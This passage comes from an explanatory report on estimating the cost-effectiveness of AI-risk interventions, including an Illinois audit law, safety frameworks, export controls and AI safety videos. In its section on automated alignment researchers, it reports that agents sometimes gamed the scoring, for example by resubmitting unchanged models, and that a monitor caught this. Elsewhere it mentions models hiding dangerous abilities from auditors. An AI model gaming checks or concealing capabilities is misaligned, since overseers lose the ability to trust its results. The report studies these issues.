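Congress could change the counterfactual again. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new auditing rules on developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Trahan has since proposed letting more protective state laws stand. The Illinois law also lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal law instead. If Congress was going to require similar audits from 2031 anyway, Illinois brought them forward by just three years, and the campaign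 should get credit only for reducing risk during those years. If a quarter of the total risk falls within them, the original 0.8 basis points becomes 0.2.

Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that all three speakers on a Washington panel in December doubted Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. This makes a federal replacement before 2028 look fairly unlikely, though it is weak evidence about 2031.

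The same reasoning counts against funding a campaign for an identical law in another state today. Illinois's law already covers the firms that matter, so a second one would mostly require them to send the same report to another office. A second law might be useful as insurance against repeal in Illinois, or if it were stronger and required auditors to test models.

### From an audit to a safer model

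The 2% hides the whole theory of change. To estimate it, the evaluator can imagine a developer that is on course to cause a catastrophe and ask what would have to happen for an audit to stop it. The percentages below are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| The problem shows up in something the auditor reviews | 40% |
| The auditor notices it | 25% |
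| The developer fixes it in time | 40% |
| The fix is enough to prevent the catastrophe | 50% |

The product is 2%. Writing out the steps makes some of the law's weaknesses easier to see. The first step fails if a model hides an ability so well that the developer's own tests miss it, because the paperwork will show no problem. The third step is doubtful because the state can't block the release, and a developer that expects to earn billions from it might prefer to pay a fine. A developer could also train and release a model between annual audits.

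This chain also leaves out deterrence. Developers might behave better because they know an auditor is coming, so audits could reduce risk without finding any problems. This effect needs its own estimate, because an evaluator who counts only the problems that auditors find will probably undervalue a law that works mainly by deterrence.

### Outcomes that someone can measure

Nobody can observe a catastrophe that an audit prevented, so evaluators use proxy outcomes, which they can measure now in place of the final outcome. Each step in the chain has different possible proxies.

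For the second step, researchers could plant serious violations in a realistic set of a developer's records and measure how many the auditors report. For the third step, they could count how many of an auditor's recommendations a developer adopts within six months. The Illinois law will also produce some data. By January 2029, and every year after, a state agency must report aggregated information on critical safety incidents to the governor and the legislature. The reporting duty appears to start a year before the audits, which would give researchers at least a short period for comparison.

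Each of these can mislead. Reported incidents might rise after audits begin because developers have become more careless, or because auditors have made them more honest. A developer might adopt 90% of recommendations by choosing the easiest ones. The developers who matter most for the 2% are also probably unusual. One that is about to cause a catastrophe may well be in a hurry or have something to hide, so it could be much less likely than the average developer to fix a problem. Planted violations may be easier to find than real ones, particularly if the auditors know that some are planted.

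Still, a good proxy can improve the estimate a lot. If a trial showed that auditors notice half of serious problems instead of a quarter, and the other steps stayed the same, the 2% would become 4% and the campaign's original cost per basis point would fall to $2.5 million.

### Ways of estimating the effect

The forecaster Nuño Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, reviews ten strategies for judging whether such work is worth its cost. He wrote the piece some years earlier for the charity evaluator SoGive. These five bear most directly on an intervention's effect:

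| Strategy | What it would mean for the audit law | Sempere's view of feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Impose audits in some randomly chosen worlds and compare how many survive | Impossible |
| Shapley values | Compare worlds with every combination of the people who helped pass the law | "Even more impossible" |
| Natural experiment | Find developers that were subject to audits more or less by chance | Unlikely |
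| Direct estimate of risk reduction | Multiply the steps, as above | With effort |
| Relative value comparison | Ask people how many other projects they would trade for the law | Yes |

Shapley values are a method from game theory for dividing credit. Suppose the campaign needs $4 million to have any effect, and two funders give $2 million each. If either withdrew, the whole effect would disappear, so each claims all 0.8 basis points for $2 million, or $2.5 million per basis point. Each then prefers the campaign to another project that costs $3 million per basis point. But together they have paid $4 million for 0.8 basis points, and the other project would have given them about 1.3 for the same money. The Shapley value averages each funder's contribution over every order in which the two could have joined. This credits each with 0.4 basis points, at $5 million per basis point, so they would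 correctly choose the other project.

To measure Shapley values, an evaluator would need to observe a separate world for each combination of participants, or 1,024 worlds for ten participants. The evaluator can still calculate them from a model. As a rough substitute, Sempere suggests reducing the estimate in proportion to the number of people needed or the number of steps. The reduction for people makes sense, but someone who has already multiplied by the chance of each step shouldn't reduce the estimate again for the number of steps.

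Natural experiments are hard to find here because developers sell the same models in states with and without audit laws. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states with frontier AI laws have effectively set a national standard. If an economist compared Illinois with a similar state that has no audit law, such as Ohio, the comparison would show little or no effect even if the audits worked perfectly, because people in Ohio would get nearly all the benefit of the Illinois audits.

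Very few companies train models this large, and hardly any will have revenue close to the law's $500 million threshold, so researchers would struggle to estimate the law's effect by comparing developers just above the threshold, which have to hire an auditor, with those just below it. Sempere proposes a similar comparison for fellowships, between applicants who barely got in and those who barely missed, but a fellowship might have dozens of applicants near the line. Comparing the same developers before and after 2028 doesn't work well either, because the accord's audits should start a year earlier and the models will have changed a great deal in the meantime.

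Sempere rates both direct estimates and relative comparisons "maybe". He warns that direct estimates are so subjective that an evaluator may fail to convince anyone else, and may eventually stop trusting them too. Relative comparisons avoid putting a number on existential risk, but they take a lot of time, and it can be hard to tell what people based their answers on. Of the ten strategies, he fully recommends only estimating intermediate outputs, such as research papers or policy engagement, and checking a project against thresholds that would settle the decision.

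He is right that nobody can randomise the final outcome. He also says that trials on proxies, such as whether laws pass, don't work in practice because most interventions have small samples, with the exception of fellowships that run over several cohorts. This seems too pessimistic about audits. There are only a few laws and a few developers, but researchers can run as many practice audits as they can pay for. They could let a random half of the audit teams copy documents and make the other half work under the restrictions that Illinois allows. About 60 practice audits in each group would usually be enough to distinguish a 50% detection rate from a 25% one. Legislators could even learn from such a trial whether that part of the law needs changing.

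The campaign's effect is harder to test, but the campaign could randomly choose which legislators to brief and then compare their votes with those of the rest. Legislators talk to one another, which would make any difference harder to detect, and votes on a popular bill might be too lopsided to show one. The result would still be better evidence than the campaign's own opinion of its influence.

None of these trials measures risk reduction in basis points. Someone still has to judge how much a better detection rate reduces the risk. That takes a subjective estimate like Sempere's, but only for the last one or two steps in the chain rather than all of them.

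### Side effects and effects of unknown sign

The chain includes only the ways audits help. Audits could also do harm, or use up resources that would have done good elsewhere.

The law could displace more useful safety work. Good auditors of AI systems are scarce, and Latham & Watkins expects the law's requirements to limit the pool considerably, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence from the developers. A researcher might stop testing models for dangerous abilities in order to check whether a company published its reports on time. A developer might also cut back on the voluntary testing it used to commission from outsiders, since it can now cite an audit.

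Governments and company boards can mistake a clean report for proof that a model is safe when the auditor checked only whether the developer followed its own rules. At the December panel, Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, said that lawmakers first have to define what an AI audit would measure. According to Keith, Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who wants stricter rules, said his colleagues were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors. Illinois requires auditors to describe their methods and the information they reviewed, which should help careful readers, but many people will probably read only the summary.

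Audits may speed up AI capabilities. Customers may buy more from an audited company, which gives it more money to train its next model. After a good audit report, a board may also approve a risky release it would otherwise have hesitated over.

It's unclear how large these effects are, and together they could outweigh the benefit. Sempere raises the same worry about the whole AI safety community, whose warnings that AI will be powerful may have encouraged people who care less about safety to build it. He notes that the rationality community, which overlaps with the AI safety community, was involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these companies' success attracted imitators.

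He suggests three responses. Funders could fund only work that seems very unlikely to do harm, such as interpretability (research on what happens inside a model), though even this might attract attention to AI. They could accept some chance of harm and include it in the expected value. Or they could argue that AI already gets so much attention that a little more makes no difference. That argument is more convincing in 2026 than it would have been in 2015, but it doesn't address the possible harms of audits, which have little to do with attention.

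The second response works for audits if the evaluator is willing to put numbers on the harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that audits have an 80% chance of reducing the covered risk by 2% and a 20% chance of increasing it by 3%, mostly through false reassurance. The expected reduction is then 1% instead of 2%, which halves the campaign's original effect to 0.4 basis points. If the chance of harm is 40%, the expected effect is zero, and above that a successful campaign increases risk on average.

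Cost per basis point is a bad measure in such cases. With a 39% chance of harm, the campaign costs $200 million per basis point, and with a 41% chance the figure is minus $200 million, although the two estimates are almost identical. The evaluator should report the expected reduction in basis points, along with the chance that it is negative.

Research into whether an intervention helps or harms can be worth more than further work on the size of its benefit. For instance, researchers could ask officials how likely a model is to have dangerous abilities, before and after showing them a clean audit report. If the officials' estimates fell much further than the audit justified, the campaign could ask legislators to make auditors state prominently what they hadn't tested. That would be an easy improvement to the law, and it might prevent much of the harm.

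### What a basis point should cost

The campaign costs the funder $4 million, but the law also requires developers to pay auditors, compliance staff, and fees that cover Illinois's own expenses. If six developers each spent $5 million a year for ten years, the total would be $300 million. The campaign raises the law's chance of passing by 5 percentage points, so its expected share of that total is 5%, or $15 million. Adding the grant brings the cost of 0.8 basis points to $19 million, or about $24 million per basis point.

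Whether to include those costs depends on who will use the estimate. A legislator should count all of them. A funder trying to get the most safety out of a fixed budget might reasonably ignore the developers' money, unless the developers would otherwise have spent it on safety, in which case the loss is another form of displacement.

The funder then needs to know whether $5 million per basis point is a good price. Sempere warns against judging that by how much the reduction in risk is worth. He once estimated that good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him, but he wouldn't pay that, because excellent ones cost less than $500. He also cites an Open Philanthropy estimate that saving the world is worth $200 trillion, or $20 billion per basis point. That estimate may be useful for comparing existential risk with global health, but it doesn't help a funder choose between AI projects, because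 the campaign would be worth funding by that standard even if it were almost 4,000 times less effective.

He proposes three thresholds instead:

- About $5.4 million per basis point is what funders would pay if they spent everything they had, which he puts at $3–15 billion, and this removed all existential risk, which he puts at 7–30%. A funder should be eager to support anything cheaper.
- Technical AI safety research serves as a benchmark in the middle. He estimates it from the community's size, its costs and the risk it has removed so far, which he guesses is between 0.01% and 2%. The median cost is about $27 million per basis point.
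- About $3 billion per basis point is the price of a project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and brings the risk from 100% to zero. Nobody should fund anything more expensive.

The campaign narrowly passes the first of these at its original $5 million per basis point. At $10 million, after allowing for the accord, it fails the first, and whether it passes the second depends on which average the funder uses for technical research. It passes comfortably if the funder uses the median cost in his simulations, $27 million per basis point, or the mean, about $94 billion, which is so high because the research achieves almost nothing in a few of them. But a funder who wants the largest expected reduction in risk should average the basis points per million dollars rather than use either figure. That average is 0.136 for technical research, while the campaign achieves 0.2 without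 the accord and only 0.1 with it, so the accord is enough to make technical research the better choice on this measure.

All of these thresholds are subjective, and some of the estimates behind them are several years old. SoGive suspects that the safety community has removed more risk than was assumed, with fewer people and shorter careers but higher costs per person. All but the higher costs would make technical research look cheaper, which would raise the threshold for the campaign.

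### Which uncertainty matters most

The simplest way to test the calculation is to change one input at a time and leave the others at their original values, before any correction for the accord or side effects:

| Input | Range | Effect in basis points | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 5% to 20% | 0.4 to 1.6 | $10 million to $2.5 million |
| Share of risk the law covers | 50% to 95% | 0.5 to 0.95 | $8 million to $4.2 million |
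| Rise in the law's chance | 1 to 10 points | 0.16 to 1.6 | $25 million to $2.5 million |
| Share of covered risk that audits remove | 0.1% to 10% | 0.04 to 4 | $100 million to $1 million |

The effect of audits changes the answer by a factor of 100, while the baseline risk changes it by a factor of 4. On these numbers, the funder should pay for research on audits before paying for another survey about extinction.

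But this conclusion depends on the ranges chosen, and informed people disagree about the baseline by much more than a factor of 4. A basis point would cost about $132 million at the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and $2 million at the AI researchers' upper quartile of 25%. Those costs differ by a factor of 66, which isn't very different from 100. The better reason to study audits first is that their effect, unlike the baseline, doesn't cancel when the funder compares the campaign with another project against the same risk.

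The factor of 100 may also be too wide. Four steps that are each uncertain by a factor of about three give a hundredfold range only if all four are at their worst or best together. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined range is closer to tenfold. The product of independent estimates is still more uncertain, in proportional terms, than any one of them, so Sempere's claim that multiplying many wide distributions often produces a narrower one is wrong in this case.

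The same arithmetic limits how much a trial can narrow the estimate. If practice audits established exactly how often auditors notice a serious problem, the combined range would shrink only from about tenfold to sevenfold, because the other three steps would be as uncertain as before. The result could still change the funder's decision. After allowing for the accord, the campaign buys 0.1 basis points per million dollars, slightly less than technical research. If auditors turned out to notice half of serious problems instead of a quarter, the campaign would buy 0.2, and the funder should switch to it.

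## What evaluations of particular interventions have found

Researchers have evaluated several real interventions, but none of these evaluations estimates by how many basis points the intervention reduces AI risk. Researchers have instead examined how training changes a model's behaviour, what AI companies promise in their safety policies, how American export controls affected Chinese AI, and how much viewing time a donor can buy by funding AI safety videos. The training experiments give the clearest results, because researchers can train a model, test it and start again.

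### Training models to misbehave less

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could invent training methods that fix known faults in other models. They chose ten faults, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (dropping a correct answer because the user disagrees). Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, and the agents ran on its Claude Opus 4.8.

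For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a method, and use it to train a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

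A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the results on each benchmark with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, while an ordinary average would give it 40%. They also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

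For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all tests in which an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. This is good evidence that the methods did more than teach the models to pass particular tests. However, they did not always eliminate the faults. In one comparison on sycophancy, the agents closed only 23% of the gap.

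Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. This produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960 in API fees, not counting the computers that trained the models, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

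But the humans submitted about four ideas per fault and couldn't revise them, while the agents made about 150 attempts per fault and could learn from each one. Picking the best of so many scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it really was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. In a fairer experiment on a related question, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that didn't.

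A funder would also want to know what developers would have done without the new methods. The main experiments compare each method with no further training, but a company that sells a model has usually trained it to be safer already. In another experiment, the researchers had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% in the automated audits, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, and it could make safety training cheaper. But the released version was going to get the full training anyway, so the method would have made it safer only if it improved on the results of that training.

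These scores are only distantly related to catastrophic risk. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A model might also behave well in a five-turn conversation and badly during days of unsupervised work. The most dangerous faults may be ones that nobody has written a benchmark for, and the agents can't work on those. The choice of proxy mattered even within the study, since agents that worked on only one benchmark didn't find methods that generalised.

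The agents also sometimes cheated. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in most of them an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Future funders of automated safety research may have to deal with agents that try harder to hide their cheating.

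### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

The Illinois auditors will check developers against their own safety frameworks, so a developer that promised very little can pass without doing much.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, analysed the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025. They classified its provisions by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action, and compared the risks it covers with the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository. By their count, the framework requests some evaluation in three categories and some research in another three, only allows evaluation in the other 18, and demands nothing in any of them.

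The study's most useful finding is that OpenAI's chief executive can reject the recommendations of the company's internal safety group or decide without it. A board committee oversees these decisions, but according to Coggins and colleagues, the chief executive co-led that committee. The finding could help someone evaluating an audit law, because it shows that a company can comply with the framework and still release a model against its own experts' advice.

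The finding that the framework requires nothing is less informative. The same is true of almost any voluntary policy, since a company can rewrite or ignore its own document. Counting categories also makes the framework look worse than it is. Its three priorities are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve themselves, which are much more likely to cause a catastrophe than, say, a model that works less well for some groups of users. It makes sense for a policy about catastrophic risk to leave out most of the repository.

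In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published a more graded assessment. They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came top with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. They also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of its competitors on every criterion:

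| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from matching the best competitor on everything |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (what the company does about a risk) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification (how it finds risks) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis (how it measures and judges them) | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The last column is useful to campaigners because a company can't easily call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it. Governance has the most room for improvement. For instance, seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. By contrast, even the best combination of promises scores poorly on analysis, which suggests that some of the methods don't exist yet.

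Stelling and colleagues say that they assessed whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that documents may not reflect what companies do. The scores therefore don't measure safety, because a company can be careful in practice but have a vague policy, or write a good policy and break it. The benchmark is also disputable because it assumes that AI companies should manage risk much as a nuclear plant does. The benchmark comes from a paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote this assessment.

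Stelling and colleagues found that companies' frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" around major decisions, including whether to pause development. California can now fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. The fines should make companies' promises more reliable, but they also give companies a reason to keep those promises vague, because nobody can prove that a company failed to do something it only said it might consider.

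Safety commitments also need to remain in place until they're needed. Stelling and colleagues found that some had weakened between versions of the frameworks without a clear justification. The most important example came later, in February 2026, when Anthropic, the company with the highest score, rewrote its framework and dropped its pledge to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

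This is one case, so it can't establish how often companies withdraw commitments, but it shows that evaluators shouldn't assume a voluntary pledge is permanent. If a company had a 20% chance of dropping a pledge each year (an invented figure), the pledge would have about a one-in-three chance of surviving five years. The chance that the pledge works when needed may be even lower, because a company can keep a pledge to pause with almost no effort until it has to pause, and that is when it has the strongest reason to drop the pledge. Years in which nothing tested the pledge are therefore weak evidence that the company would keep it.

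To find out whether safety frameworks reduce risk, researchers would have to study companies' decisions as well as their documents. They could list every model that reached one of a company's danger thresholds, then check whether the company had the promised safeguards in place before release. This wouldn't show what the company would have done without a framework, but interviews with staff and a comparison with companies that published frameworks later might help.

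### Export controls and the gap between countries

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. People often judge these controls by how far Chinese models are behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a gap of between four and 14 months.

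It's tempting to treat those seven months as the effect of the controls, but the effect is a difference:

effect of the controls = lag with the controls − lag without them

Epoch AI measures only the first of these lags. If Chinese models would have been three months behind without the controls, the controls added four months. They added nothing if the lag would have been seven months anyway, perhaps because American companies had more money and started earlier. They could even have shortened the lag, if scarcity pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. Epoch AI's figures also start in 2023, so they can't be used to compare the lag before and after the controls began.

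The size of the gap also depends on how the models are grouped. Epoch AI calculates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. Many leading open models are Chinese, so the two gaps partly measure the same thing, and neither is evidence of what causes the lag.

AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) does consider what would have happened without American pressure. It argues that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in 2019 and probably bought many more. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which cost over $100 million each. With them, SMIC might have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. The American commerce secretary testified that Huawei would make only 200,000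 AI chips in 2025, while China had legally imported about a million downgraded Nvidia chips the year before.

That is a convincing case that the controls slowed Chinese chipmaking, although the exact size of the effect is a judgement. The article is less convincing when it concludes that the controls have not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models. It relies mainly on benchmarks that show Chinese models close behind American ones. But with unlimited chips, Chinese models might have been level or ahead, so a small gap doesn't prove that the controls had a small effect. The founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip bans, not money, which is some evidence that the bans slowed it down.

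Economists can sometimes estimate what would have happened without a policy by comparing changes in two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. If sales fall by 10% at firms that become subject to export controls and grow by 5% at similar firms that don't, the estimated effect is a fall of 15 percentage points. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses this method to study firms' finances. The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. It is also much easier to apply to thousands of firms than to a few leading AI developers, who all face the same chip rules.

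The closest thing to such a comparison for AI itself measures open-source activity. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often developers on GitHub forked a project, or copied it to work on it themselves. They looked at the weeks around four American policy announcements between August 2022 and December 2024. For projects related to large language models, forks rose by 0.143 per project per week among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. The difference, 0.131, is about one extra fork per project every eight weeks. The researchers also checked other kinds of software to separate a response in AI from a general rise in Chinese activity.

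This evidence is suggestive but has several weaknesses. GitHub's public records don't reliably show where a developer lives, so Jin and colleagues assigned activity by time of day, counting the first 18 hours of the day as Chinese and the last six as American. If they used universal time, as GitHub does, much of Europe's working day and part of America's would count as Chinese. One of the four announcements was the CHIPS Act, which mainly subsidised American chipmaking. DeepSeek also released its V3 model less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls, which could easily have increased Chinese interest in language models by itself.

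Even a perfect version of this study would not show how much better or worse Chinese models became, because forks measure interest in AI software rather than model quality. It does point to a possible side effect of the controls. Jin and colleagues suggest that uncertain access to foreign technology makes open models more attractive, and they found that Chinese research shifted towards methods that need less computing power. The think tank CSIS sees a similar effect in hardware, arguing in *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that the controls have mainly sped up the adoption of Chinese equipment. This is compatible with AI Frontiers' view that the controls slowed chipmaking, since a policy can reduce output now and still produce a more independent industry later.

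It's also unclear how strictly the controls have been applied. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably still reach Chinese users. AI Frontiers reports that a shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained over two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A study of the controls can therefore estimate what they achieved as governments enforced them, but it will probably underestimate what strict enforcement could achieve.

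A government deciding what to do next needs to know what difference changing the rules would make, so the most useful estimates here are those about a specific decision. The think tank CFR, for example, calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would provide more AI computing power than China could produce for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Working out the effect on Chinese AI would also require estimates of how many of the chips would go towards training, how much better the models would get, and how many chips the buyers would otherwise have smuggled.

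None of these studies estimates the effect on catastrophic risk, and it isn't obvious that the effect is good. If Chinese developers are further behind, American ones might spend longer on safety, or they might use the lead to build more powerful models sooner. And if the controls encouraged Chinese companies to release open models, they may have made misuse harder to prevent, because a company can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. People who agree on all the numbers above could still disagree about the policy, depending on whether they worry more about a race or about terrorists.

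### What a dollar buys from AI safety YouTubers

Grants are easier to measure in one respect, because the funder knows what they cost. Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to estimate cost-effectiveness in AI safety, as GiveWell does for global health charities. Marcus Abramovitch makes grants through the funding platform Manifund, where his co-author, Austin Chen, works. They started with videos because these are public and their viewing figures are easy to collect.

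Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, which they calculate like this:

quality-adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

- The audience weight is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population, and higher for people with more influence. An audience consisting only of the US president might get a billion.
- Fidelity measures how well a video gets an important message across. The reference point is the average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber, which gets 1.
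- Alignment runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the message matches the one that the evaluator most wants people to hear.

Dividing by the cost gives each channel's viewer-minutes per dollar. The cost is net of income from advertising and sponsors, and it includes the market value of the creators' time even if nobody paid them. Miles's channel, for example, had an estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes for about $1 million, or 32 minutes per dollar before any weighting.

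Abramovitch and Austin found that good channels produce roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, compared with about 8 minutes per dollar for YouTube adverts and 10 for paying people the average global income to watch. This comparison overstates the channels' advantage because only their minutes are adjusted for quality. Without the adjustment, Miles's videos get about four times as much viewing time per dollar as adverts, which is still good but a much smaller advantage.

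The weights matter a great deal. Miles's audience got a weight of 12, partly because everybody mentioned Miles first when Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety creators. Michaël Trazzi, who makes interviews and short clips, got an overall weight of 0.1 for his TikTok account, so a minute of Miles's videos counted as much as about 120 minutes of Trazzi's clips. Trazzi replied that people probably name Miles first because Miles was the earliest, and gave his own TikTok account a weight of 1.

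Trazzi also objected to the data. He said the analysis had undercounted his viewing time by a factor of ten and that his clips had cost $8,000, not $24,000. These corrections raised his score from 18 to 389. Abramovitch accepted that the data might contain errors but defended the cost, which he thought should be $26,000 if it included 13 weeks of Trazzi's time. Using Trazzi's minutes and Abramovitch's cost gives a score of about 120. Two well-informed people could therefore disagree by a factor of more than 20 about how many minutes a dollar had bought, before considering the weights.

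Abramovitch was right to count unpaid time, since otherwise a project could look more cost-effective just by not paying anyone for a few months. The stronger criticism is that a unit based on minutes watched favours long videos if the first minute with a new idea is worth more than the hundredth. Jeff Kaufman, a commenter, said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than four million watch for an hour, although the second adds up to more minutes. Abramovitch answered that people rarely change their lives because of a one-minute clip, and that the value of extra minutes falls only slightly.

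Another commenter, Michael Dickens, recalculated the results as views per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217, the second-placed channel got 36, and Miles got 7. When Dickens combined views and minutes with a geometric mean, TikTok fell to fifth. So the original finding that short clips are poor value depends heavily on which unit is used, and Abramovitch and Austin have no evidence about which unit best predicts what viewers do.

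Counting actions would get closer to what a funder wants. One small channel's video, made solely to get viewers to email their political representatives about AI, led to more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views. A much more elaborate video by another channel, with 1.4 million views, apparently led to far fewer. But emails are also an imperfect measure, because a funder who paid only for emails would neglect videos that persuade people to change careers years later.

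Three people told Abramovitch that they work in AI safety because of Miles's videos. If they were the only ones, the channel would have cost about $330,000 per career. He spoke to a small number of people, so there are probably more. If there were 30, the cost would be about $33,000 each, though some of them might have entered the field without Miles. This estimate is rough, but it is more useful to a funder than a total of 31.6 million minutes. A fairly inexpensive survey could improve it by asking people who recently entered the field what they had watched and what they would have done otherwise.

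The analysis also measures average rather than marginal cost-effectiveness, as its authors point out. Mox, a venue connected with Manifund, has already used a figure of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar to promote a three-month fellowship for 20 new video makers. That figure comes from existing creators, and beginners will probably do worse on average, because people notice successful channels and forget most of the failed ones. However, one very popular graduate could justify the cost of the whole programme.

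The exercise was still worthwhile, because the authors published their numbers, critics found mistakes within a day, and anyone could copy the spreadsheet and change the weights. Few other AI safety grants have had this kind of scrutiny. In April 2026 a commenter on Trazzi's *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025) asked about progress, and Chen replied that Manifund had no similar analyses under way or planned.

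### A laboratory trial that could test a safeguard

Researchers have also studied AI risk with randomised trials, which medicine uses to establish cause and effect. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a trial of whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people to use either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet, and both groups attempted tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence, and the trial found no significant benefit from AI. However, only four or five people in each group completed the sequence, and today's models are considerably more capable.

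The trial measures a risk, but a small change would make it a test of an intervention. Researchers could add a third group whose AI model has a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks dangerous biological questions. The safeguard's effect would be

share of the added risk removed = (success with AI − success with filtered AI) ÷ (success with AI − success with internet only)

In an invented example, 10% of people succeed with the internet alone, 30% with an unfiltered model and 15% with a filtered one. The filter removes 15 of the 20 percentage points that the unfiltered model adds, or 75%. Such a comparison would be much better evidence than a count of the dangerous questions the filter blocks, because it accounts for people who rephrase a question or find the answer elsewhere.

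The formula also shows that such a trial would waste money if AI doesn't help novices, because the filter would have no benefit to remove and the result would be meaningless however well the filter worked. The trial would also have to be larger, with about 120 people in each group, or 360 in total, to have a good chance of distinguishing 30% from 15%.

Even a clear result would apply only to novices in a supervised laboratory, working on harmless tasks for a few weeks. Terrorists might have more training or more time, and could switch to a model without a filter. An evaluator would still have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how many of them the filter would stop.

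### Where the measurements stop

All four kinds of evaluation measure the early links of a theory of change fairly well and the last link hardly at all. For each of them, researchers could probably measure at least one more link:

| Intervention | What researchers measured | A further link they could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Behaviour in benchmarks and short audits | Behaviour after more reinforcement learning and during long tasks |
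| Safety frameworks | The wording of commitments | Release decisions after a model crosses a threshold |
| Export controls | Chip supply, open-source activity and gaps between models | How much training computing power Chinese developers lost |
| Grants for videos | Viewing time per dollar | Career changes that would not have happened otherwise |

Evidence about an early link is most useful when it is negative, because if one link fails, the later ones usually don't matter. For example, if a training method doesn't reduce deception even on a simple benchmark, a funder can drop it without considering catastrophic risk. A positive result is much less conclusive, because the method might still fail in a more capable model or fix a fault that would never have caused a disaster.

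These evaluations can also help a funder choose between two actions of the same kind. If two training methods target the same fault in the same model, the one that corrects more of it is probably the better choice, since the steps from correcting the fault to reducing risk are similar for both. The funder can't use these scores to compare a training method with a video channel, because benchmark points and viewer-minutes have no common unit. The funder would have to judge how much a less deceptive model, or another person working on AI safety, would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

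## Asking experts to rank interventions

A funder who can't convert benchmark points into viewer-minutes can ask experts which project they would rather see funded. This is cheap, takes a few months, and puts every option on one scale.

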